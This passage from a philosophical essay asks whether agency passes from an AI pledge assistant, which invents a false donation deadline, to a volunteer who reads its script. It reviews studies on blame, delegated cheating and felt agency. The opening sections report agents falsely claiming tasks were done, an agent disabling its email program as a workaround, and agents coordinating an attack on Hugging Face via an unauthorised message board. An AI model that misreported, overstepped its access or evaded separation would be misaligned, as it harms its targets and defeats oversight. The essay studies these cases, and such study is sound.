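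The study does not show how often any of this would happen in ordinary use. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. People also started most of what the agents did. The framework activated each agent every half hour by default and let it schedule its own tasks, so an agent could in principle have pursued a goal step by step without a prompt. But the agents rarely did so, and usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Faulty scheduling software may have been part of the reason, but even after the researchers repaired it, they did not see the agents start working this way.

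The results were mixed when judged by the changed-obstacle test. The agents often got stuck during installation and needed human help, but occasionally one solved a long problem by itself. One agent set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding suitable tools, noticing mistaken assumptions and trying fixes. People had suggested the goal, but the agent found its own way around the obstacles.

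Another agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email program without properly checking whether the information was gone, and this workaround did not achieve the goal. Several agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Anyone who applies the test should therefore check what has changed and not rely on the agent's report.

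A much larger incident took place outside any such study in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's figures, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, are about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the board, with about 700 agents taking part in the attack.

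Coordination on that scale is hard to explain unless many agents used other agents' messages as input for their next steps. It is less clear how many got the goal itself from those messages. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how a test's scoring program worked. Agents facing the same test might arrive at that aim separately and use the board only to share the work. One could test this by cutting some agents off from the board and seeing whether they still pursued the same goal. The roughly 500 agents that did not take part are also hard to interpret, because the totals don't separate agents that saw a call to join and ignored it from those that never saw one.

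One agent could act on another's message without a person's agreement. Chail and Gavalas each had to travel somewhere and could turn back, whereas stopping the agents' attack depended on OpenAI noticing it or on enough agents declining to continue.

### A maintainer who refused

People can also decline to act on simulated intent. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code, but the maintainer, who decides which contributions become part of the project, refused.

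The agent's output had a target and was somewhat insistent, so its behaviour simulated intent at least as well as the pledge assistant's text does. The agent still needed the maintainer's consent to get the code into the project. It pressed for that consent, but the maintainer read the request and accepted none of it.

A maintainer is also in a better position to refuse than the volunteer, because the maintainer's job is to judge contributions and the code can be inspected. The volunteer is there to make calls, and the script gives her no way to check its claims about the sponsor. The charity could change that by giving her the sponsor's number and having somebody approve each email before the mail program sends it.

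## The argument that agency passes to those who act, premise by premise

When the volunteer phones a donor and reads out the false deadline, she does something that the assistant's text called for and that no person planned. One can argue from this that an exercise of agency has spread from the assistant to her. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The system's outputs are organised around a goal.
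2. The recipient acts because of those outputs, and her act advances the goal.
3. If an act advances a goal because a process organised around that goal elicited it, the act is part of an exercise of agency directed at the goal.
4. Nobody else involved holds the goal in the form the system gave it.
5. Therefore, the exercise of agency is spread over the system and the recipient.

This reconstruction combines claims that different writers make separately, and a writer who accepts one premise may reject another. Dennett's followers and Dung would accept premise 1 for many systems. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, defines a chatbot's agency as a capacity for goal-directed action that lets it respond to users, influence their decisions and adapt to context. That covers premise 1 and much of premise 2, though the study denies that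 present systems have human-like autonomy or intentionality. Two philosophers of joint action come closest to premise 3, Roth in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (2004) and Story in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency* (2020), but they write about human beings. Mark Carrigan comes close to premise 4 in *The proto-agency of LLMs*, suggesting that language models can generate purposive courses of action themselves, although they rely on human purposes.

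A writer can use the phrase "distributed agency" without accepting the whole argument. *Generativism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, uses it to mean the division of cognitive work between a learner and an AI system. According to the paper, the learner's agency neither moves to the system nor lies wholly in either of them, and people cannot fully delegate responsibility to the system.

The word "goal" must also mean the same thing in every premise, or the argument is invalid. If the goal is 200 pledges, premise 4 is false, because the charity chose that target. If the goal is for donors to believe in the Friday deadline and give because of it, premise 4 is plausible, but premise 1 then requires the assistant's outputs to be organised around that belief as well as around pledges. The strongest version of the argument uses this second, narrower goal throughout. Ward and colleagues' definition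 of intention gives that version some support, because under it the donors' belief is an intended means to the pledges.

### Organised around a goal, or only seeming so

People attribute agency too readily, as Wong warned, and this is one reason to doubt premise 1. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that observers can attribute intention to a system because of their own habits of interpretation rather than the system's capacities, and that claims about artificial intentionality need independent support. The volunteer may be doing this when she reads the assistant's first-person plan and concludes that the assistant is trying to get pledges.

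The premise requires only organisation, however, and one can check for that without relying on anyone's impression. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies Bratman's idea of intention as commitment to AI systems that take the initiative. If the assistant's outputs are organised around the donors' belief in the deadline, such a commitment should make later outputs fit the story. The email should name the same day as the script, and the assistant's answer to a question about the sponsor should be consistent with both. If the next email instead gives Sunday as the last day of matching, the deadline was probably a stock phrase. Premise 1 would then fail for the narrower goal, though it might still hold for the pledges.

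*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds that a system does not become more agentic simply because it can perform more actions. Connecting the assistant to the mail program would therefore not make premise 1 more likely to be true.

Barandiaran and Almendros could accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion, because they distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state, so its purpose comes from outside the system performing it, whereas an agent defines its own actions. A person and a machine can perform the same task, such as writing an appeal, but only the person acts. On this view, the assistant's outputs may well be organised around a goal, but premise 3 is false because such organisation is not enough for agency.

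### The recipient's own reasons

Premise 2 looks easy to establish, since the volunteer would not have mentioned Friday if it had not been in the script. But she also acts for her own reasons. She phones because she thinks well of the charity, and she mentions the deadline because she believes it is real and that donors would want to know. If her reasons fully explain the call, the assistant's goal may seem unnecessary to the explanation.

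The word "because" can introduce a cause or a reason. The script is clearly a cause of the call, but it is doubtful that the assistant's goal is the volunteer's reason for making it. Roth notes in *Entitlement to Reasons for Action* that it is controversial to make sense of what people were up to by citing reasons they did not have in mind when they acted. The volunteer who believes in the deadline does not have in mind that a made-up date will push undecided donors into giving. That thought may help a psychologist explain why a call with those words took place, but it does not describe what she took herself to be doing.

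A defender can reply that premise 2 needs only the causal reading. If asked, the volunteer will say that she is phoning this donor now because his name is next on the list, and that she mentions Friday because the matching ends then. Those are her reasons, but she got them from the assistant's output. Her affection for the charity explains why she makes calls at all, but not why this call has this content. This reply saves premise 2 but leaves more for premise 3 to establish, because people's reasons depend on many things that are not agents, as when a shopper buys an umbrella because of a dark cloud.

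The word "advances" raises a smaller difficulty, because the donor would have given after the email alone. Premise 2 is true of the call only if an act can advance a goal by being enough to achieve it, even when something else would have achieved it anyway.

### From one person's intention to another's act

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Roth argues that people who act together must be able to act directly on one another's intentions, much as each acts on their own intentions. Story applies this idea to instructions, using the example of a woman who phones a colleague in their shared office and asks him to find a document. She tells him to check the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf and finally her desk, where he finds it. After they hang up, he scans it and emails it to her.

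Many philosophers think an instruction gives its recipient a reason to weigh against other reasons. Story thinks it communicates an intention, which the recipient typically adopts without deliberating for himself about what to do. The search therefore expresses the woman's agency as well as the man's, and there is no sharp line between what she is doing and what he is doing.

Premise 3 is broader than this in two ways. It requires only a process organised around a goal, not an intention like that of the woman on the phone. It also covers any act that the process elicits, whether or not the recipient has taken up the goal, while the man knows that he is following the woman's instructions. Other things that move people to act can help us decide whether Story's idea plausibly extends this far.

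### Wills, maps and forecasts

An executor sells a dead woman's house and gives the money to a lifeboat station because her will requires it. It is natural to say that he is carrying out her wishes, and perhaps that her agency has outlasted her. The woman had a real intention when she made the will, and the law gave the will authority. If an exercise of agency is distributed here, it is distributed between the woman and her executor, and nobody would count the will itself as a third party. If the executor refused, the will could not respond, and a court would have to replace him.

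A treasure map has an author too, but the person who uses it may not share the author's aim. Suppose a smuggler draws a map so that his partner can recover a chest, and a century later a stranger finds the map and digs up the chest for himself. The smuggler wanted his partner to have the chest, so the stranger's digging does not advance the smuggler's goal, and premise 3 does not apply.

One of Aesop's fables is a harder case for premise 3. A dying farmer tells his sons that there is treasure in the vineyard. They dig up the whole vineyard and find nothing, but the vines bear an excellent crop, as their father had intended. His plan elicited the digging, and the digging advanced his goal, so under premise 3 the digging was part of his exercise of agency. One can object that he exercised agency only in telling the story, and that the digging was an effect of it. The sons never adopted his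 aim, and they were not following his intention as the man in the office followed his colleague's. The same objection applies to the volunteer who believes in the deadline.

Premise 3 rightly excludes a weather forecast that leads a man to take an umbrella, because the forecast was not organised around keeping him dry. The forecaster wanted to be accurate and would have made the same forecast if the man habitually left his umbrella at home. The premise might apply to a forecaster who exaggerated storms to keep people off the roads.

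### An actor's order and a moving pointer

An actor playing a general shouts "Open the gate!" A new stagehand thinks the order is real and opens the gate to the street. He does what the general wanted, but the general does not exist, and the actor only wanted to perform the scene, so neither exercises agency through the stagehand. If a language model is playing a character, as Shanahan and his colleagues suggest, this is the closest comparison.

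The actor and the assistant may nonetheless respond differently to someone who hesitates. If the stagehand asks whether he should really open the gate, the actor will carry on with the scene or explain that it is a play. If the volunteer says that she would rather not mention Friday, the assistant may give her a more persuasive reason to mention it.

However, adjusting to a reluctant recipient is not enough for agency. A planchette, the small wheeled pointer on a Ouija board, moves from letter to letter while several people rest their fingers on it. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* attributes the movement to an idea that guides the players' muscles without conscious intention. The pointer amplifies their tiny movements, and because they do not feel themselves moving it, they often credit a spirit. Henry Farrell, in *large language models are uncanny*, compares language models to this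 pointer. Both turn contributions from many people into a specific message that nobody intended. Farrell calls the output a by-product of collective agency without an agent of its own.

Suppose the pointer spells out "sell the house" to one of the players. If she hesitates and asks again, it may spell out "sell now". But the pointer adjusts because players in the room are moving it. The people whose writing went into the assistant's training are not present when it revises a request, and they know nothing about the volunteer. Carrigan's reply to Farrell mentions a program that tries different methods until it solves a problem. Carrigan agrees that language models are not agents, but does not see how to explain this behaviour without mentioning intentions, even if those intentions are "parasitic upon human intentions".

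A car's navigation system also adjusts without anybody's help, working out another route if the driver misses a turn. Her driving still does not exercise the device's agency, because she chose the destination. If somebody had secretly changed the destination, she would be serving that person's goal. Adjustment therefore supports the argument only when no person holds the goal the system adjusts towards.

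### When the recipient balks

Premise 3 becomes more plausible if it also requires that, had the recipient declined, the process would have changed its output to get the act or a substitute for it. This condition excludes the will, the map, the forecast and the actor's line. Story's example still qualifies, because the woman gave a new instruction after each failed step. The man scanned the document after she had hung up, but she could have phoned back if it had not arrived.

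The pledge assistant meets this condition only if it can receive the volunteer's replies. If the charity has it write one script and then switches it off, the script is more like the map. The same text could therefore be part of an exercise of agency in one arrangement but not in another. In a longer exchange, the division of labour can also change between messages. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* describes control shifting between user and chatbot as they redistribute work such as setting goals and assessing progress.

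How the assistant adjusts also matters. If the volunteer refuses to mention Friday, it might write her an honest script. That would suggest that it was organised around getting pledges, a goal the charity shares, and could do without the deadline. If it instead claimed that the sponsor had confirmed the date that morning, or took her donors off her list and emailed them the deadline, that would be better evidence that it was organised around the donors' false belief. The argument requires the second kind of adjustment, because willingness to drop the deadline would support premise 1 only for the wrong goal, that of getting pledges.

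The objection from the fable remains. A swindler also changes his story when his victim balks, yet the victim's payment seems to be something the swindler brings about rather than part of his agency. Story can explain why the man in the office is different, because the man adopts his colleague's intention and knows it is hers. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for aims that recipients knowingly take over. The volunteer who believes in the Friday deadline takes over the aim of telling donors about it, but not the aim of deceiving them.

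It is also unclear whether anyone can adopt a simulated intention. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can "command and be commanded", but deny that the models have purposes of their own. On their view, the volunteer can follow an order that is nobody's. A follower of Dennett could answer that there is an intention for her to adopt if the assistant's outputs are organised and adjust in the right way.

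### Tracing the goal back to people

One objection to premise 4 is that the goal came from people. The charity asked for pledges, and the developer trained the model that produced the words. Rehak holds that the outcomes of AI systems result primarily from design decisions. Even the variation in ChatGPT's answers comes from random parameters that its developers deliberately built in. Rehak thinks calling such systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them for their own purposes.

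One can accept this account of where the outputs come from and still defend premise 4. Suppose a woman rolls a die to choose among six restaurants. She chose to roll, and has no grounds for complaint if she gets the one she likes least, but she did not choose that restaurant. Similarly, the developer chose to include randomness, and the charity chose to let the assistant write to donors unsupervised. Both may have to answer for the false deadline it announced, but neither chose to announce it.

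A better objection is that the deadline is only a means to the charity's own goal, not a new one. When a manager tells a salesman to win a contract, the aim is still the manager's even if the salesman picks the tactics. But if the salesman offers a bribe that the manager would have forbidden, the manager did not aim to bribe the client. This is why the premise includes the words "in the form the system gave it". Premise 4 is plausible if the charity would have rejected the false deadline, but much less plausible if it wanted pledges by any available means.

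Even if premise 4 is true, it does not follow that the assistant holds the goal, and perhaps nothing does. Farrell also compares language models to markets, where events can look like the work of an agent without any real intention behind them. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to go back to premise 1 and find evidence that the assistant steers towards the false belief.

### When a system's agent-like properties explain a harm

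The charity may care less about whose agency was involved than about whether the assistant's likeness to an agent contributed to the donor's loss. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* addresses a question of this kind. An "agential profile" specifies how far a system has each of eight properties: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence.

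Some of these properties help people recognise an agent. A runner will be careful around a stray dog because it has a body, moves by itself and persists over time. Flexibility and learning are harder to see, but they make it more difficult for people to keep to their own goals when dealing with a system. Crook argues that modern AI systems are often flexible and able to learn but lack the properties that put people on their guard.

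The danger arises when a system is adversarial towards a person. In Crook's definition, that means it behaves as if maximising a measure whose value depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals that she chooses on reflection, such as her health or career. The system need not represent them. Crook proposes that a system's profile helps to explain a harm if four conditions hold:

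1. The person suffers the harm as a result of acting against her higher-order goals in an interaction with the system.
2. The system behaves as if maximising a measure whose value depends on her doing so.
3. Without the system's agent-like properties, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.
4. If she had recognised the system as agent-like to a suitable degree, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.

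Crook's main example is a video recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching. Many users say they spend more time on such platforms than they would like, and platforms funded by advertising need their attention. One study Crook cites found that recommender systems contributed to excessive use of video websites. The evidence for condition 4 is weaker. Crook cites experiments in which people's responses to a system changed depending on how researchers described it, but he calls this evidence merely suggestive and says the condition is the most contentious.

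In the pledge case, the donor meets condition 1 only if her gift went against something she had chosen on reflection, such as saving for a course. Even then, she dealt with the assistant only through the volunteer and the mail program. Condition 2 is also doubtful. The assistant behaves as if it were maximising pledges, but a pledge counts equally whether it frustrates a donor's goals or serves them. Condition 3 is easier to meet, because a program that only filled in names on a standard letter would not have made up a deadline. Condition 4 may well fail. The donor already knew that the messages came from people who wanted her money, and realising that an AI system was pursuing pledges might not have made her doubt the deadline.

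The volunteer fits condition 4 better. She lost no money, but if honesty is among her higher-order goals, she may see having misled someone as a harm to herself. If she had thought of the assistant as something that tries whatever brings in pledges, rather than as a printed script, she might have checked with the sponsor. The assistant's profile might then help explain why she passed on the deadline, even if it does not explain why the donor believed it.

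Someone can apply all four of Crook's conditions without accepting that agency passes to anyone. Condition 2 is worded "as if", so it requires no real intention, and none of the conditions makes the person's act part of the system's agency. Crook also presents the profile as one explanation among several, alongside people's psychology and the rest of a product's design. A case that met the conditions would therefore be evidence that the assistant's agent-like organisation mattered to the harm, but not that premise 3 is true.

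### What remains if a premise fails

If premise 2 fails because the volunteer would have said the same thing without the script, no agency has passed to her. If any other premise fails, a weaker conclusion still follows. For example, if premise 4 fails because the charity wanted pledges by any means, the goal is the charity's, and the assistant, the volunteer and the mail program share only the work of carrying it out.

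If premise 1 fails because the deadline was a stock phrase, the text still contains steps that somebody can follow, so it passes on only a plan, as a cookbook passes on a recipe. If premise 3 fails but the volunteer has taken up the target of 200 pledges, she uses her own agency to pursue an aim she did not set herself. More than one of these weaker conclusions may be true of the same call.

| Recipient | Agency spread over system and recipient | Execution spread | A plan passed on | Own agency on a borrowed aim |
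|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who believes in the deadline | At most for telling donors about Friday, not for deceiving them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she has taken up the target |
| Volunteer who suspects it is false | Possibly for the deception too, if she has taken up that aim | Yes | Yes | Yes, and she may know what it involves |
| Volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing | Only if any elicited act counts | Yes, without her knowledge | She follows the script, but not as a way to get a gift | No, she is practising |
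| Mail program | Only if delivering a message counts as acting | Yes | No, it makes no use of the plan | No |

The case of the volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing is a serious problem for the full argument. The assistant's script elicited her words, and they helped to get the donor's money. Premise 3 therefore makes her reading part of an exercise of agency directed at that result, even though she believes no donor is listening. To avoid this, a defender can require the recipient to take up the aim. But then the rehearsal falls outside the argument, and we can say only that she unknowingly carried out a step of the campaign.

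The volunteer who has suspicions comes closest to sharing the aim of deceiving donors, but that may not make her the best case for the full argument. On Story's account, people typically adopt an instruction without deliberating for themselves. If she weighs her doubts and decides to phone anyway, she has deliberated, and the call looks more like her own choice made on somebody else's suggestion. She fits the account better if she notices that something is wrong but keeps working through the list out of habit.

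On the standard view, the mail program does not act, so premise 2 fails for it unless "acts" means only "does something". Like the telephone, it is part of the execution. An AI publicity agent that took over the mail program's job would be a better candidate. Barandiaran and Almendros note that people can give language models goals in ordinary language, and that the models can partly check whether their results match those goals. If such an agent reported a failure and the assistant gave it a new instruction, the exchange would closely resemble the search for the document in Story's example, but it would be doubtful whether either the assistant or the agent had an intention.

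## What experiments show about felt and attributed agency

People who hear about the pledge case will have opinions about who caused the donor's loss, whether or not any agency passed to the volunteer. Psychologists have collected such opinions about other harms involving AI. They have also tested whether acting through a machine makes people behave worse, and whether it weakens their sense of having caused the outcome.

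### Who caused the bank hack

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments about a fictional crime. Participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. In the basic version, a user had asked the system to "generate money quickly", and it decided by itself that hacking was the best way. The pledge case is similar because the charity set a harmless target and the assistant came up with a dishonest way to reach it.

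The participants were native English speakers living in the UK or the US. On separate scales from 0 to 100, they rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how far each could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. The scores did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

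Fifty people read the basic version. On average, they rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown (80 against 42), more blameworthy (78 against 45) and better able to foresee the result (68 against 38). On each measure, the average gap between the two ratings was roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the standard deviation of those gaps (effect sizes of 0.66 to 0.78). Participants also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without Brown (38), although in the story his request triggered the hack.

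Carro and Lagnado then varied who decided what. In one version, Brown explicitly ordered the hack. In another, he only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set itself the goal of getting money as a way to gain influence. In a further experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| Version | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
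| Brown orders the hack, the AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his plans, the AI chooses the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hack, Brown does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out (effect size 0.52) and much more blameworthy (0.96). When he only asked for money, they rated the AI higher on both cause (0.69) and blame (0.48). Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, arguing that when a machine seems to be under someone's control, people focus on the person controlling it rather than on the machine.

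However, letting the AI choose its goal as well as the means made almost no further difference. If people were responding to the amount of autonomy, the AI's ratings should have risen again. The results fit better with the narrower idea that people look for whoever decided on the harmful act. Brown's blame rating of 49 is also odd, since he had asked for nothing. Some of that may come from having to rate everyone the story named.

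### The same act by a person and by an AI

Participants blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. An AI that hacked a bank under orders got a blame rating of 47, compared with 87 for a human who did so (effect size 1.51). When the hacker chose the crime, the ratings were 74 for the AI and 94 for the human (effect size 0.94). For giving the order, they were 57 for the AI and 87 for the human. Role sometimes mattered more than being human, since the AI that chose to hack got more blame than the man who had asked it for money.

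Carro and Lagnado suggest that a person is free to refuse an instruction, so following it is a sign that they share its aim, whereas an AI under orders seems compelled. Participants were not randomly assigned to the stories, which weakens the comparison. Those who read the swapped stories were recruited separately and were about seven years older on average. Still, the separate samples alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

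The volunteer who suspects the deadline is false resembles Brown when he acts on the AI's order, except that Brown knows he is committing a crime, while she only suspects a falsehood. We can infer little from the results about the volunteer who believes the deadline, because nobody in these stories was mistaken about what he was doing.

### A developer, and an AI in two parts

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown 86 for cause and 88 for blame, the developer 78 for both, and the AI 54 for cause and 49 for blame. They also thought the developer was better able than Brown to foresee the losses, although it was much further from the crime.

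In the version where the AI chose to hack, participants rated the developer, who had failed to test it properly, about as much of a cause as the AI. Brown's causal rating fell to 38, from 51 in the earlier story that left the developer out, while the AI's stayed much the same. The fall is surprising because the new story gave Brown an additional fault, leaving the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

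Carro and Lagnado also divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, participants rated the tool 78 for cause and 79 for blame, and the language model 69 and 70. Brown's causal rating was 25, half his rating when the story described a single AI system, though he had made the same request. When he ordered the hack himself, dividing the AI made little difference. People might similarly see the charity as less of a cause if someone described the assistant as a language model plus several tools.

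### When it is unclear who made the mistake

These stories state exactly who did what, which is often unknown in real cases. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of bank loan processing errors that did not say which of two teammates was at fault. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, people gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In one study, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. The researchers did not register their designs in advance.

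Nyilasy and colleagues also explain their result by perceived autonomy, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose. This is compatible with the bank hack, where the AI got most of the blame only when participants were told outright that it had made the decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a similar finding for legal decisions. As AI involvement rose, the average responsibility attributed to humans fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while that attributed to the AI rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the scenarios described how much authority the human kept, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had read.

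### Delegation and cheating

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a die-rolling task to test how people behave when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one US cent per point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a program in one of three ways.

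| Condition | What participants decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | What to report for each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Which of three sets of example reports the program should learn from | About 50% |
| Goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

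In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that setting a goal lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. About half of the participants delegated whatever the method, though the researchers had expected more to do so when the method let them be vague.

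Some of the 85 per cent who were not in the honest 15 per cent may not have set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would probably have counted as a cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, so the categories are unlikely to have produced the effect.

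The programs were simple algorithms, so a machine can have this effect without simulating intent. The charity's staff also gave the assistant only a goal, and they may be more willing to accept a false deadline than to write one themselves. However, a target of 200 pledges does not set profit against honesty as openly as the dial did.

Köbis and colleagues next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between human and machine agents. In a further task, people reported income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

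Human and AI agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. About half the human agents refused, even though refusing lost them money. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions increased the models' honesty most. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The human results suggest that a volunteer offers some protection against a dishonest script, provided she can tell it is dishonest.

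People may also delegate to a machine because they expect it to take some of the responsibility. In an experiment on dividing money, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found that participants who involved an AI gave the recipient less, and that participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This correlation does not show whether the belief led them to delegate or helped them excuse delegating.

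### The feeling of being the author

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an act and its effects. Researchers can ask people about it, but someone who has done harm may play down their part to avoid blame. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* gives this as a reason for measuring the feeling indirectly.

The usual indirect measure of felt agency is intentional binding. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key and this causes a tone, the two events seem closer together in time than they are. When the movement is involuntary, the events seem further apart. Researchers therefore ask people to estimate the interval and take an underestimate as a sign that they felt they had caused the tone.

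Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both kinds of measure in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. They underestimated the interval between the key press and the voice, but not the interval between the voice and the movement. When asked, however, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it if the computer had chosen at random. Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not instinctively feel that they cause what a computer does on their instructions, but can judge that they do. However, the second interval began with the computer's act rather than the participants' own, so binding may have been less likely there anyway.

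The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. An AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported less responsibility when an AI assisted them, but the indirect measure rose in the difficult cases. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people working with a virtual partner reported less control but showed stronger binding.

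*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) gives a reason to doubt researchers who consider binding more honest than self-reports and would therefore say that these people felt more like authors than they admitted. In the experiment, 46 students used a mechanical arm to press virtual buttons alone, with another student, or with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. On a scale from -3 to 3, students rated their sense of agency at 2.57 when alone, 0.24 with a partner and -2.24 with the computer. Their average time estimates, used to measure binding, did not differ reliably.

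Having one's hand dragged to a button did not weaken intentional binding, as it should have if binding measured the feeling of authorship. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effect of a movement, and they cite an experiment in which people showed it when they merely watched a virtual arm press a key. But among students working in pairs, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, so the measure may still carry some information about the feeling. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call the measure "widely used, though debated".

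People's reports of feeling in control are easier to interpret, but *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part. A volunteer who says she was only reading the script may be describing her experience accurately and still have misled the donor.

### Whether judgements can settle where agency lies

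Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive rather than prescriptive, yet they say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap because participants still held humans causally responsible. But people can blame somebody who does not meet the conditions for blame, so participants' ratings cannot rule out a gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the US, Japan and Germany, found that people blame AI systems, although philosophers tend to find this implausible. It warns philosophers not to infer how people think from their own moral convictions. Inferring what is right from how people think is no safer, because an AI that receives a blame rating of 74 may not deserve any blame.

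Ratings like these may also help predict how jurors will react, because legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, though jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another. The cheating experiments support the recommendation that organisations make staff spell out or approve what a system does for them. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis was asked who should be responsible when machines behave unethically, and he began with users who knowingly or subtly encourage it. This is a reasonable moral view, but the die-roll experiments did not test it.

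Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is a status others ascribe. They can reply that people's judgements help determine what counts as an agent, much as what people accept as payment helps determine what counts as money. Carro and Lagnado's participants were willing to blame an AI, and on this view that is some evidence that the AI in the story had part of an agent's status.

The slider ratings are weak evidence, because participants risked nothing by giving them and never had to demand an explanation or impose a penalty. Brown's ratings also halved when the story divided the AI into two parts, so a status based on them would change with the wording. If only consistent treatment confers the status, researchers would have to study how people treat real systems over time.

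Even consistent treatment would not settle every question. Whether the donor would have given without the phone call does not depend on what anyone thinks. Whether blame is justified also depends on more than people's readiness to blame. If the donor blames the volunteer and then learns that she had good reason to believe the deadline was real, the donor has a reason to withdraw the blame, no matter how many other people still blame her.

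## Who is morally responsible when several parties contribute

Even if agency in the pledge case extends over several parties, responsibility may not extend over the same ones, because something can have a part in an act without sharing responsibility for it. A blind man and his guide dog find their way to the station together, and if the dog leads him through somebody's flower bed, the dog is not to blame, though it did much of the steering. Responsibility can also fall on people who had no part in an act. The charity's director may owe the donor an explanation even if she never saw the script. We therefore have to assess each party's responsibility separately.

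### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, and both go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that a person acted of her own accord, not because somebody pushed her. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what might result, or would have known if she had taken reasonable care.

Philosophers disagree about what control is. Some hold that a person controls an act only if she could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this view in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and has secretly arranged to make him do it if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza later argued that a person has control when the process that leads her to act responds to reasons.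 The volunteer's case is a milder version of Jones's. She could have declined to phone, and the fact that the email would have misled the donor anyway does not by itself excuse her call.

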